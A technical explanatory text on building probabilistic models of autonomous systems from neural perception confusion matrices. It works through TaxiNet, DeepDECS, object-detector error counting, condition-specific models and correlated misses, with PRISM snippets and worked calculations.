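Once a detector exists, engineers can measure its error rates instead of guessing them. They run it on images whose true state they know and count the results in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true state and a column for each possible report. Neural network developers routinely make these tables to evaluate their networks, so a modeller can often start from an existing one.

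### From counts to probabilities

To build the perception abstraction for TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues used 11,108 labelled taxiway images from their industrial partner. For the aircraft's heading, they proceeded as follows:

1. They divided the true heading into three bands: straight (within about 12 degrees of the centre line), left, and right (each from there out to 35 degrees).
2. They ran TaxiNet on every image and converted its estimate, a number of degrees, into one of the same three bands.
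3. They counted how often each true band led to each reported band.
4. They divided each count by the total of its row.
5. Whenever the aircraft in the model is in a given true band, they used that band's row as the probability distribution of the report.

The counts were:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
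| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

If C[s, s_est] is the count for true state s and reported state s_est, the probability of that report is

α(s, s_est) = C[s, s_est] / (total of row s).

For a straight heading reported as straight, this gives 4,748/7,035 = 0.675. In the PRISM model, each row of the table becomes one rule. With names in place of the model's numbers for the bands, the rules are:

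```
[look] heading=straight -> 0.675 : (report'=straight)
                         + 0.304 : (report'=left)
                         + 0.021 : (report'=right);
[look] heading=left     -> 0.043 : (report'=straight)
                         + 0.957 : (report'=left);
[look] heading=right    -> 0.377 : (report'=straight)
                         + 0.107 : (report'=left)
                         + 0.516 : (report'=right);
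```

TaxiNet puts 70% of all the images in the correct band, but it correctly classifies 95.7% of left headings and only 51.6% of right headings, possibly because of the camera's position. It also classifies 10.7% of right headings as left, which could make a controller steer the wrong way.

The choice of bands affects what counts as an error. A TaxiNet estimate of 12 degrees counts as wrong when the true heading is 11, because it falls into the next band, while an estimate of 11 counts as right when the true heading is 0. TaxiNet's average heading error is 7.86 degrees and each band is about 23 degrees wide, so there are probably many such cases. Narrower bands would separate small errors from large ones, but each row would contain fewer images.

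The columns don't have to match the rows. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* generalises the method to reports of any kind, so the rows could be distances to an obstacle and the columns "reported" and "not reported".

### Why the rows and not the columns

A row lists the probability of each report given the true state. For the correct report, this probability is called recall in machine learning. Dividing by the column totals instead would give the probability of each true state given the report, which is called precision for the correct state. The model uses the row because, at each step, it already contains the true state and draws a report.

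Recall and precision can differ widely. TaxiNet's recall for left headings is 95.7%, but its precision is only 46.1%, because just 2,010 of the 4,360 images it reports as left show a left heading. For straight headings, recall is lower than precision, at 67.5% compared with 85.0%. A modeller who mistakenly used precision instead of recall would give the network a 15% chance of misreading a straight heading, less than half the measured 32.5%.

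Precision also depends on the mix of images. If the data set had ten times as many images of straight headings, with the same proportions of errors, the precision for left headings would fall from 46.1% to 8.5%, although neither the network nor the rows would change. In operation, the mix depends on the controller, because one that steers well keeps the aircraft straight most of the time. A modeller can't know that mix before analysing the loop, but doesn't need to, because the Markov chain produces it from the rows.

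### Two errors in a row

A loop with heading alone shows how the matrix leads to an accident probability. Suppose the controller turns the aircraft one band to the right when the report is "left", one band to the left when it is "right", and otherwise keeps the heading. The aircraft starts out straight. The quickest way to exceed the 35-degree limit is for TaxiNet to report the straight heading as left, so that the aircraft turns right, and then to report the right heading as left, so that it turns right again. The probability of this is

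0.304 × 0.107 = 0.0325,

or about 1 in 31. With perfect perception it would be zero.

The opposite case, in which the aircraft turns too far left, has probability zero in the model because TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images. If the images are independent, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.14%, at 95% confidence. Here that would add only 0.021 × 0.0014, or about 0.00003, to the risk, but in another system an error that never occurred in testing might cause an accident. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using formal proofs about the network to establish that such errors cannot happen.

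The group's own model also includes position. It divides the distance from the centre line into five bands of 3.2 metres and uses a separate five-by-five confusion matrix for them. The controller responds to both the position and heading estimates. The model ignores speed. PRISM calculates the probability that an aircraft starting on the centre line with a straight heading leaves the taxiway or exceeds the heading limit within a fixed number of steps. A short run is enough because the system steers only between waypoints set by a separate planner.

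### Rejecting suspicious images

The group also tested a check to catch bad estimates before they reach the controller. They used a method from their earlier work to extract rules from TaxiNet that link the values of individual neurons to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule combines eight conditions on these values. The network computes the values anyway, so checking them takes little extra time. If an image meets a rule's conditions, it fails the check and the system takes another image. After M failures in a row, the system hands control to a fail-safe such as the pilot.

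Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 pass, or 82.1%. The model represents the check with one more rule, which in simplified form is:

```
[photo] !passed & fails<M -> 0.821 : (passed'=true) & (fails'=0)
                           + 0.179 : (fails'=fails+1);
```

Here `fails` counts consecutive failures, and the loop moves on to the estimate once an image passes. The error rates come from new confusion matrices that include only the images that passed.

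The group published its results as charts, but it also published the complete code in an extended version. For a run of three control steps, the code of Păsăreanu and colleagues gives these probabilities:

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Heading exceeds 35 degrees | 1.71% | 0.76% |

The check cuts both risks by more than half, but it also causes handovers. If the system hands over after three failed images, it does so in 0.6% of steps (0.179³), or about 1.7% of three-step runs. If it waits for five failures, that falls to about 0.06% of runs. These figures rely on the model's assumption that a second image of the same place has the usual 82.1% chance of passing, but a dirty lens might make every image fail. The model also uses the same pass rate everywhere on the taxiway, although the group notes that a separate rate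 for each state would be more precise.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead protects the TaxiNet loop with a monitor that follows the sequence of estimates and aborts when the sequence violates the assumption under which the rest of the system is safe. The monitor can therefore react to a dangerous series of estimates even if no single image looks suspicious.

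### How much could the counts be off?

TaxiNet classified 211 of 1,972 right headings as left. This count would vary slightly between samples of the same size, and the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 9.3% to 12.1%. Because of this uncertainty alone, the risk of two wrong turns to the right in the heading-only loop could be anywhere from 2.8% to 3.7%.

The model checker FACT computes confidence intervals that account for all the measured rates in a model together. The modeller replaces the measured probabilities with parameters and supplies the counts they were calculated from. For right headings, the probabilities 0.377, 0.107 and 0.516 become z₁, z₂ and 1 − z₁ − z₂, and the modeller gives FACT the counts 744, 211 and 1,017.

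Given a safety property and a confidence level, FACT returns an interval for the probability of an accident. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. The intervals were narrower with the image check than without it.

The method was slow, and FACT, unlike PRISM, could not analyze anything longer than the shortest run in the study within two hours. The group also left out all transitions with a count of zero. The intervals therefore reflect uncertainty about how often TaxiNet makes the errors it made in testing, but the omission rules out errors it never made. Other methods put intervals on the detector's error rates themselves. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* does this to keep its model conservative.

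### What the TaxiNet numbers assume

The calculation requires a representative set of independent images for every state. If the photographs all come from sunny days, the error rates may be wrong for rain, and FACT's intervals will not account for this because they cover only chance variation between samples. If the images are not independent, the intervals will be too narrow. For example, if the images came from video in which every ten consecutive frames were nearly identical, the 1,972 images of right headings would carry about as much information as 197 independent ones. The margin of error on the 51.6% recognition rate would grow from about 2 percentage points to about 7, though the rate itself could stay the same.

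The group also assumes that the distribution of images stays fixed over time. Each row is an average over all the conditions in the data set, but an aircraft may spend a whole journey in one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that TaxiNet reports right headings as left 5% of the time by day and 33.5% at dusk, and a fifth of the images are from dusk. The average is the measured 10.7%, but an aircraft taxiing at dusk faces about three times that rate. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification* therefore builds a separate abstraction for each environment condition, and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step to validate the guarantees in a deployment setting.

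The group modeled the position and heading estimates as independent to keep the Markov chain simple. But both estimates come from the same image, so glare could spoil both. If each were wrong 30% of the time, the model would make both wrong in 9% of cases, while the true figure could be as high as 30%. This could make the computed accident risk too high or too low, depending on the controller, because two errors may reinforce each other or cancel out. A joint confusion matrix would remove the assumption but would need 225 cells (15 rows by 15 columns), compared with 34 in the two separate matrices. With 11,108 images, many of the joint matrix's cells would contain few examples or none.

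Păsăreanu and colleagues describe their analysis as "average-case" rather than worst-case. Their industrial partner was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities, and was retraining the network based on the confusion matrices. That seems sensible, because a network that recognises only half of all right headings needs more work whatever the exact accident probability is.

### Designing a controller around the errors

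The controller in the TaxiNet study was already fixed, but Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) use confusion matrices to design the controller in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*. Their method, DeepDECS, starts from a Markov chain that assumes perfect perception and has the controller's decisions as unknown parameters. It then adds the detector's errors and searches for good parameter values.

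The main example is a robot that travels between waypoints, for instance in a warehouse. At each waypoint, another moving machine is nearby with probability 0.8. If it is, the robot is on a collision course with probability 0.25. A small neural network uses the other machine's relative position, speed and direction to predict whether the two will collide. The controller then decides whether the robot goes on or waits and looks again. At least 90% of journeys must be free of collisions, and within that limit the designers want to minimise both collisions and travel time.

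DeepDECS runs one or more checks on each prediction. One check passes a prediction if the network's confidence, after a correction that makes it match the network's actual accuracy more closely, is at least 80%. Another passes it if no small change to the input would alter the prediction. DeepDECS makes a separate confusion matrix for each combination of check results. With the confidence check alone, 59% of the 49,000 test inputs pass, and the two matrices together contain these counts:

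| True situation | "Collision", passed | "Clear", passed | "Collision", failed | "Clear", failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 2,302 | 180 | 2,786 | 353 | 5,621 |
| No collision course | 1,266 | 25,095 | 8,447 | 8,571 | 43,379 |

When the robot is not on a collision course, the network is right for 95% of the inputs that pass but does no better than chance (50%) on those that fail.

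The model has to draw the prediction and the check result together, so the general formula divides each count by the total for the whole row. On a collision course, for example, the probability of a "clear" prediction that passes is 180/5,621, or 3.2%. (The paper's worked example divides by the passed or failed inputs separately. That correctly gives the accuracy within each group, but the four numbers for each true situation then add up to 2, so they can't serve as transition probabilities.)

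The controller receives the prediction and the check result but not the true situation. Combining the rows with the 25% chance of a collision course shows how dangerous each signal is:

| Signal | Probability of a collision course |
|---|---|
| "Collision", passed | 82% |
| "Collision", failed | 46% |
| "Clear", failed | 10% |
| "Clear", passed | 1.8% |

Calculating the same probabilities from the columns of the test data would give wrong values, such as 65% instead of 82% for "collision, passed", because only 11% of the test inputs are collision courses.

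The benefit of the check is easiest to see in a hand calculation for one stretch between waypoints. In the study's model, the trip itself takes 9.95 units of time, each wait adds 5 and a collision adds 2.57. Some simple controllers then compare as follows:

| Controller | Collision risk | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Never waits | 20% | 10.5 |
| Waits when the network predicts a collision | 2.8% | 12.3 |
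| Goes only on a "clear" that passes the check | 1.2% | 14.0 |
| Has perfect perception and waits when on a collision course | 0% | 11.2 |

Without the check, a controller could also reach a risk of 1.2%, but only by waiting after every "collision" prediction and after a randomly chosen 83% of "clear" predictions, which would raise the average time to 22.6. The check saves so much time because it identifies which "clear" predictions are more likely to be wrong.

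For the robot, DeepDECS makes this comparison by trying every probability of waiting after each signal, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With one check there are four signals, so there are 11⁴, or 14,641, possible controllers. PRISM analyses each one. DeepDECS discards those that break the 90% limit and keeps the Pareto-optimal ones, which no other controller beats on one objective without doing worse on the other.

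An earlier version of the study, *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), set a looser limit on collisions and measured how far these controllers fell short of the best ones with perfect perception. The average distance was 0.20 with no check, 0.14 with the confidence check, 0.13 with the check for small input changes, and 0.11 with both, so either check alone gave most of the improvement.

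For comparison, Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers as if the network were always right, and the predicted results differed from the actual ones. The predictions for the robot were too pessimistic because the network raises many false alarms, and a designer who treats them all as real expects too many collisions. Only two of the designs appeared to meet the 90% limit.

### Does better information always help?

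Fewer misses can make a fixed controller more dangerous, as with the car that stopped on a railway crossing. The DeepDECS group proved that this problem disappears if the designer is free to choose the controller. Whatever a controller achieves with an imperfect network, some controller with perfect perception can achieve too, because it knows the true state and can imitate the network's errors by drawing random numbers with the same probabilities. So if no controller with perfect perception meets a requirement, improving the detector will not help meet it.

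For a similar reason, adding another check never makes the best available controller worse. Even a check that is always wrong is useful, because its errors show up in the confusion matrices and the controller can act on the opposite of its result. If a check is random, the controller can ignore it.

The proof assumes that the probabilities are exact, however, and each additional check divides the test data into smaller groups. One check produces two confusion matrices, and three can produce eight. Only 180 of the robot's 49,000 test inputs are collision courses that the network classified as clear and the check passed, yet these errors account for all the collision risk of the controller that proceeds on these signals. A third or fourth check could reduce such counts to a handful. DeepDECS does not compute confidence intervals, so a controller might rely on a signal that looks safe only because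 the test data contained few errors of that kind by chance.

The group tested its robot controllers in simulated journeys of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints. The longer the journeys, the closer the collision rates and travel times came to the model's predictions. This is good evidence that the Markov chain correctly combines the error rates with the robot's behaviour. But the test inputs came from the same simulator, so the agreement is no evidence that the error rates would hold for a real robot.

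## Is the error that was counted the error that matters?

TaxiNet returns one estimate per image, which is simple to compare with the truth. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. Filling in a confusion matrix first requires a rule for which boxes count as finding which objects. The same output can have very different miss rates under different matching rules.

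### One output, several scores

*Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) sets out the choices behind such a count. In one example, the detector finds only the rear end of a truck. Suppose the truck is 16 metres long and the detector draws a box of the right width around the last 4 metres. Under one common rule, a box matches an object if its centre lies within 2 metres of the object's true centre. Here the centres are 6 metres apart, so the test records a miss (no box matches the truck) and a false positive (the box matches no object). Another common rule requires the area shared by the detected and true boxes to be at least half the area they cover together. Here it is a quarter, so the test again records both errors.

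But for a car behind the truck, the position of the rear end matters most, and the detector got that right. A rule that compared the rear edges would record no errors. The 2-metre rule can also be too loose. If a pedestrian stands on the kerb and the detector places them 1.9 metres out in the road, the detection counts as correct even though it may make the car brake.

Most of the other choices on the checklist can turn an error into a non-error in the same way:

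| What happens | One way to count it | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| The detector reports a pedestrian with confidence 0.4 | Miss, if the threshold is 0.5 | Correct, if the threshold is 0.3 |
| It draws two boxes around one pedestrian | One false positive | No error |
| It reports a cyclist as a pedestrian | One miss and one false positive | Correct detection, wrong class |
| It does not report a cyclist hidden behind a truck | Miss | Outside the test |
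| It reports a car correctly but 0.2 seconds late | Misses at the start | No error, if the test backdates the report |

Applying the same error-counting rules to every detector may be enough to rank them, but a formal model needs rules that match its controller. The tracking benchmark of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives with labelled objects, leaves computing time out of its count. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 4 metres in 0.2 seconds, so counting a late report as if it had arrived on time makes the detector look better than it is for the controller.

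*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) explains that a detector reports only boxes with a confidence score above a threshold, and that average precision, the most common summary measure, combines results from many thresholds. A vehicle normally runs with one threshold, so the modeller needs the counts at that threshold and can't recover them from average precision.

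The rate of false positives is also hard to calculate, because it is unclear how many opportunities the detector had to make one. Hoss points out that a list of objects has no entries for empty places, so testers can't count the correct reports of nothing. The modeller therefore has to choose a denominator. Fifty phantom objects in 1,000 frames give a rate of 5% per frame. If the model divides the scene into ten patches of road and samples a report for each, the rate is 0.5% per patch.

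### Frames, gaps and braking

A test can count errors per frame or per object. Suppose a car ahead stays in view for 100 frames, at ten frames per second, and the detector misses it in five of them. The miss rate is 5% per frame but 0% per object, since the detector found the car in the other frames. Both rates are the same whether the five misses are scattered or consecutive, but consecutive misses leave the car undetected for half a second.

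That difference can determine whether the vehicle crashes. In highway simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead was missing from the reports for more than 0.4 seconds and then reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. A controller that kept a record of the vehicle might have handled the same gap safely.

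Many other errors would hardly affect the driving. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score each miss by the braking needed to avoid the object. If the object's speed is constant, the required deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t)),

where Δv is the speed at which the car closes in, R is the distance and t is the reaction time. At 10 metres per second and with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a stationary object 50 metres ahead requires about 1.1 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. At 10 metres it requires 7.1, which is close to an emergency stop. An ordinary miss rate gives both misses the same weight.

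For false positives, the group adds up the speed the car would lose while the phantom object lasts. One phantom lasted 19 seconds, or 39 frames. The braking it would have caused never exceeded 1.6 metres per second squared, but the car would have lost 7.2 metres per second in total, about 26 kilometres per hour. This phantom would count as 39 errors if errors were counted by frame, or as one if they were counted by object.

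On nuScenes and a second driving data set, Argoverse 2, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the group's thresholds for a critical error. The share depends on those thresholds, and the check for possible collisions ignores lanes and road boundaries. Kaul and colleagues recommend the scores for finding errors worth studying, but not as a substitute for closed-loop testing, because the scores describe how hard a car would have to brake, and whether it does so depends on its controller.

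### Counting by what the controller does

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, put the controller into the calculation. In their example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells. On the pavement beside cell 57 there is either a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car has to stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop otherwise. With `G` for "at every step", the requirements are:

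```
G ( no pedestrian ⇒ car is not stopped at cell 56 )
G ( pedestrian and car at cell 56 or beyond ⇒ car is stopped at cell 56 )
G ( car is not stopped at any of cells 1 to 55 )
```

At each step the detector reports "pedestrian", "object" or "empty", and the controller treats that report as correct. After "pedestrian" the car slows to stop at cell 56. After "object" it slows to one cell per step, and after "empty" it speeds up. The car can change its speed by only one cell per step at a time.

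To build the Markov chain, the group looks up where each possible report would send the car. Reports that lead to the same movement share a transition, and their probabilities add up:

Pr(s₁, s₂) = Σ C(y, x), over all reports y that take the car from s₁ to s₂,

where C(y, x) is the probability of report y when the truth is x. A model checker then computes the probability that the car meets the requirements.

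The effect is clearest when the car starts at ten cells per step. It needs 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells to stop, which is exactly the distance from cell 1 to cell 56, so it has to slow down at every step. The invented confusion matrix gives a real pedestrian a 10/15 chance of the report "pedestrian", 2/15 of "object" and 3/15 of "empty". At the first nine looks, mistaking the pedestrian for an object does no harm, because the car slows down either way. At the tenth, only "pedestrian" will make it stop. The probability of stopping in time is therefore

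(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895.

Counting every wrong class as a failure would give (10/15)¹⁰, or 0.017, about a fifth of that. The same confusion is harmless nine times and decisive once, a difference that a single accuracy figure for the detector doesn't show.

The group also varied the detector's recall and precision for pedestrians. With higher recall and lower precision, the car stopped more reliably for pedestrians but also stopped more often when there were none. Maximising recall, the usual advice for safety-critical detectors, therefore made one requirement easier to meet and another harder.

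### Adding distance and propositions

In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (2023), the group replaced the invented matrix with measurements. They ran YOLOv3 on front-camera images from 85 nuScenes scenes and made two changes to how they counted errors.

Each 10-metre band of distance, up to 100 metres, has its own confusion matrix. At each step, the Markov chain uses the matrix for the car's current distance from the crossing.

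They also counted propositions instead of objects. A proposition here is a statement that the controller acts on, such as "there is a pedestrian". A car that stops for one pedestrian will also stop for a group of five, so it is enough for the detector to find one of them. Within 10 metres, the two ways of counting gave these results:

| What the test counts | Total | Correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
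| Individual pedestrians | 152 | 31 | 20% |
| Frames whose only labelled objects are pedestrians | 81 | 22 | 27% |

The car's chance of meeting its requirements was low, around 20% when its top speed was one cell per step. At low speeds, using separate matrices for each distance roughly doubled the probability, and using propositions also raised it. Badithela and colleagues attribute the low figures to the detector, which used a single camera, had not been trained on nuScenes and did not track objects from frame to frame. With random matrices in which the detector recognised more than 99% of pedestrians, the probability was close to 100%.

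The group calls the new results less conservative, but a higher probability is not necessarily more accurate. In a frame with several pedestrians, the detector needs to find only one to make "there is a pedestrian" true, so the 27% may be too high for someone waiting alone at a crossing. The group also ignored all detections that matched no labelled object. The 2,722 entries for empty scenes within 10 metres therefore contain no false positives, and the car in the model can never stop for a phantom pedestrian at that distance.

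*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's doctoral thesis, repeats the count with PointPillars, a detector that uses lidar (laser distance measurements). Lidar covers the whole area around the car, which exposed a flaw in grouping by distance alone. If the detector misses a pedestrian 8 metres ahead but finds another 8 metres behind, "there is a pedestrian within 10 metres" is true in both the labels and the detector's reports, so the test records a success. The thesis therefore divides each distance band into patches about as wide as a car and checks the proposition in each patch. The share of correct answers fell because a pedestrian detected behind the car could no longer make up for one missed in front.

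### What a pooled rate hides

The counts in the thesis also show how an average over object types can mislead. Within 10 metres, the lidar detector correctly reported 64% of pedestrians and 90% of other objects. If a modeller pooled the two groups into one class of obstacles, the error rate would be 18%, half the 36% for pedestrians alone.

Distance affects detection accuracy for some types of object but hardly for others. The share of correct reports for pedestrians stays between 60% and 66% at all distances up to 40 metres, while for other objects it falls from 90% within 10 metres to 69% at 31 to 40 metres. The tables contain no pedestrians beyond 40 metres, probably because the evaluation had a limited range. (Hoss lists cut-offs of 40 to 50 metres for the nuScenes tracking benchmark, depending on the class.) A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second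 squared after a half-second delay needs 50 metres to stop, so the data provide no error rate for the pedestrian detections that matter most at that speed.

An example with two bands shows what pooling does to a safety result. Suppose a test produced these counts:

| Distance | Objects | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 metres | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| 30 to 60 metres | 200 | 92 | 46% |
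| Both bands | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

A slow vehicle approaching an obstacle gets two distant looks and three close ones before it is too late to brake. A fast vehicle needs more than 30 metres to stop, so only the two distant looks count. If misses at different looks are independent, the crash probabilities are:

| | With the pooled rate | With a rate for each band |
|---|---|---|
| Slow vehicle | 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 | 0.46² × 0.01³ = 0.0000002 |
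| Fast vehicle | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.46² = 0.21 |

The 10% average is correct, but it overstates the slow vehicle's risk by a factor of 47 and understates the fast vehicle's by a factor of 21. A safety engineer who used it might slow down the wrong vehicle. Two bands may still be too few, since the miss rate also varies within each band.

Weather can do more damage than distance because, like dusk in the TaxiNet example, it often lasts for the whole approach. Suppose the detector misses 1% of obstacles in clear air and 91% in fog, and 1 approach in 10 is foggy. The average miss rate is again 10%, and the pooled model again gives the vehicle with five looks a crash probability of 0.00001. The true probability is

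0.9 × 0.01⁵ + 0.1 × 0.91⁵ = 0.062,

or about 1 in 16. Nearly all of these crashes happen in fog, where the five looks fail together.

### A separate model for each condition

The separate abstractions in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* matter because TaxiNet puts the heading in the right band for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The kind of error also changes with the light. When the aircraft was centred and straight, the network's output was correct for 964 bright images and gave a left heading for 44. For dark images, it was correct 499 times and gave a left heading 621 times.

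An expert lists the conditions and supplies sensor readings for every state in each one. The group then builds one Markov chain per condition, in the same way as in the original TaxiNet study, and adds two steps:

1. They define scenarios, each of which is one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps. For TaxiNet, these are 20 steps in bright light and 20 steps in the dark.
2. For each scenario, PRISM computes a summary (A, b). For every starting state, b contains the probability of an error during the scenario, and A contains the probability of finishing in each of the other states.

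Summaries can be chained without running PRISM again. If scenario 2 follows scenario 1, the error probabilities for the pair are b₁ + A₁b₂, because the vehicle either fails in scenario 1 or finishes it in some state and fails in scenario 2 from there. The probabilities of the final states are A₁A₂.

A small example from the paper has two safe states. With the names "off-centre" and "centred" added, its summary is:

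| Start | Ends off-centre | Ends centred | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-centre | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Centred | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If the vehicle starts off-centre and goes through this scenario twice, the probability of an error is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

For TaxiNet, an error again means leaving the taxiway or exceeding the heading limit. The group computed the probability over two scenarios for several kinds of start. Because the exact start is uncertain, each figure is the worst case among all starts that fit the description with a probability of at least 90%:

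| Light | Starts centred and straight | Starts within 4.8 metres of the centre line, at any heading |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| Pooled images | 30.7% | 46.2% |

From a centred and straight start, the pooled model overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates the risk in the dark by almost half. An airport that used the system only in good light would reject it because of the pooled figure, and one that used it at night would underestimate the danger.

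The order of the conditions also matters. From the less precise start, the risk is 37.1% if the bright stretch comes first and 57.0% if the dark stretch does. A likely reason is that good light gives the aircraft time to correct its position before the network becomes unreliable.

### Bounding the risk when the order is unknown

Nobody can list in advance every sequence of light and dark that an aircraft will meet. The group therefore proved a rule that covers all sequences of a given length. It uses a condition φ on where the vehicle is likely to be at the start of a scenario, and a limit ε on the error probability. For every scenario, a solver has to confirm that:

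- if the start satisfies φ, the probability of an error is at most ε;
- if no error happens, the vehicle's likely position at the end satisfies φ again.

After k scenarios in any order, the probability of an error is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

φ holds again after each scenario the vehicle survives, so the vehicle survives the next one with probability at least 1 − ε.

In the small example, let φ require that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The riskiest permitted start is off-centre with probability 0.7, which gives an error probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. (The paper uses 0.15, which is slightly too low for this start.) If the vehicle survives, its probability of being off-centre is 0.48/0.83, or 0.58, so φ still holds. The rule then gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.83² = 31.1% on the risk over two scenarios, about one percentage point above the exact figure of 30.1%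 for this start.

To find a suitable φ, the group picks a value of ε and allows only starting states with a risk of at most ε in every scenario. If the solver finds that a surviving vehicle could violate this condition, the group tries a higher ε.

For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark, ε = 0.306 works. The limit is then 51.8% for two scenarios and 83.9% for five, which is too high to guarantee safety. The 51.8% can be lower than the 55.1% for two dark scenarios because it excludes some of the starts that the 55.1% figure includes. In bright light alone, ε = 0.01 works, and the limit after ten scenarios is 9.6%.

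The group's other test case is a simulated race car modelled on F1Tenth, a competition for small autonomous cars. A neural network estimates the car's state from 21 lidar values. The conditions are types of track segment: straight, left turn and right turn. An error is a collision with the edge of the track or a failure to finish a segment within 30 steps. The controller always knows which type of segment it is on, and from a straight heading it never fails if it also receives the true state. All the risk in these results therefore comes from errors by the network or from a poor starting position:

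| Four segments | Error probability from a centred, straight start |
|---|---|
| Four straights | 0% |
| Four right turns | 6.9% |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 6.0% |
| Four left turns | 33.8% |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 51.4% |

One left turn at the end of the last sequence is more dangerous than four in a row, possibly because of the car's position when it reaches the turn. Four left turns have an error probability of 80.4% when the car starts on the right-hand side of the track, and the earlier segments may leave it on that side. A separate failure rate for left turns, averaged over all starting positions, would not show how the risk depends on where the car starts.

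For tracks made of all three types, the smallest ε that worked was 0.74, which makes the limit useless after one or two segments. Without left turns it was 0.13, which gives a limit of 42.7% for four segments. That is still far above the 6.9% for four right turns, partly because the rule assumes the worst permitted result every time. For straights alone, the limit is zero at any length. The group advises caution about the probabilities because the models are coarse. It recommends using them to see where the system needs work, such as on left turns.

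The method is fast enough to make such comparisons practical. Computing all the summaries took about 80 seconds for TaxiNet and 6 minutes for the race car, and finding the worst cases for the fixed sequences then took less than 0.2 seconds in total. Getting the data is a greater obstacle, because the expert has to supply readings for every state in every condition.

The rule also covers changes in conditions only when they happen between scenarios. If a cloud darkens the taxiway for five steps, a 20-step scenario that is all bright or all dark does not describe what happens. Single-step scenarios would allow light and dark to alternate in any pattern, but the limit would then have to hold over 20 times as many scenarios.

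## Can error rates be multiplied across frames and across detectors?

The five-look vehicle's crash probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, is correct only if misses at different looks are independent. Suppose instead that the detector still misses 10% of looks in the long run, but that after a miss it misses again with probability 0.8. The probability of five misses is then

0.1 × 0.8⁴ = 0.041,

or about 1 in 24, which is some 4,100 times the independent figure. A test on separate photographs can't tell these two detectors apart, because both miss one look in ten.

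### A Markov chain for misses

To represent this persistence, the modeller gives the detector two states, "detecting" and "missing". Let a be the probability that a miss follows a miss, b the probability that a miss follows a detection, and π the long-run share of looks that are misses. In the long run the detector must enter the missing state as often as it leaves it, which gives the balance equation

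(1 − π) × b = π × (1 − a).

With π = 0.1 and a = 0.8, b is 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.022. Misses then come in runs of 1/(1 − a) = 5 looks on average, with an average of 45 detections between runs. If misses are independent, a and b are both 0.1 and the average run is 1.1 looks long. In PRISM, the chain takes two rules:

```
[look] miss  -> 0.8   : (miss'=true) + 0.2   : (miss'=false);
[look] !miss -> 0.2/9 : (miss'=true) + 1-0.2/9 : (miss'=false);
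```

Persistence also changes the comparison between the controller that brakes on one report and the one that waits for two in a row. Suppose that false alarms persist in the same way, so that one follows another with probability 0.8, while their long-run rate stays at 0.01:

| Over five looks | Brake on one report | Brake on two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, independent misses | 0.00001 | 0.013 |
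| Crash, persistent misses | 0.041 | 0.065 |
| Needless braking, independent false alarms | 0.049 | 0.0004 |
| Needless braking, persistent false alarms | 0.018 | 0.013 |

Persistence makes the choice of controller matter much less, because the second look mostly repeats the first.

The independence assumption also overstates the benefit of a faster camera. If the camera takes nine pictures in the time it previously took five, the crash probability under independence falls from 0.1⁵ to 0.1⁹, or 1 in a billion. But a patch of glare lasts just as long at the higher frame rate. If the modeller adjusts *a* so that misses persist for the same time as before, the crash probability with nine pictures is 0.0407, almost exactly what it was with five.

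### Why misses persist

A trained detector normally gives the same answer to the same image, so it is likely to repeat a mistake when the next image is nearly identical. Some causes of error last for many frames. Black paint absorbs laser light for as long as the car is in view, a trailer keeps its unusual shape, and low sun may blind a camera until the road bends. Other disturbances vary from frame to frame. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) suggest treating errors caused by rain or snow as independent, but not errors caused by the way an oncoming car's surface reflects light.

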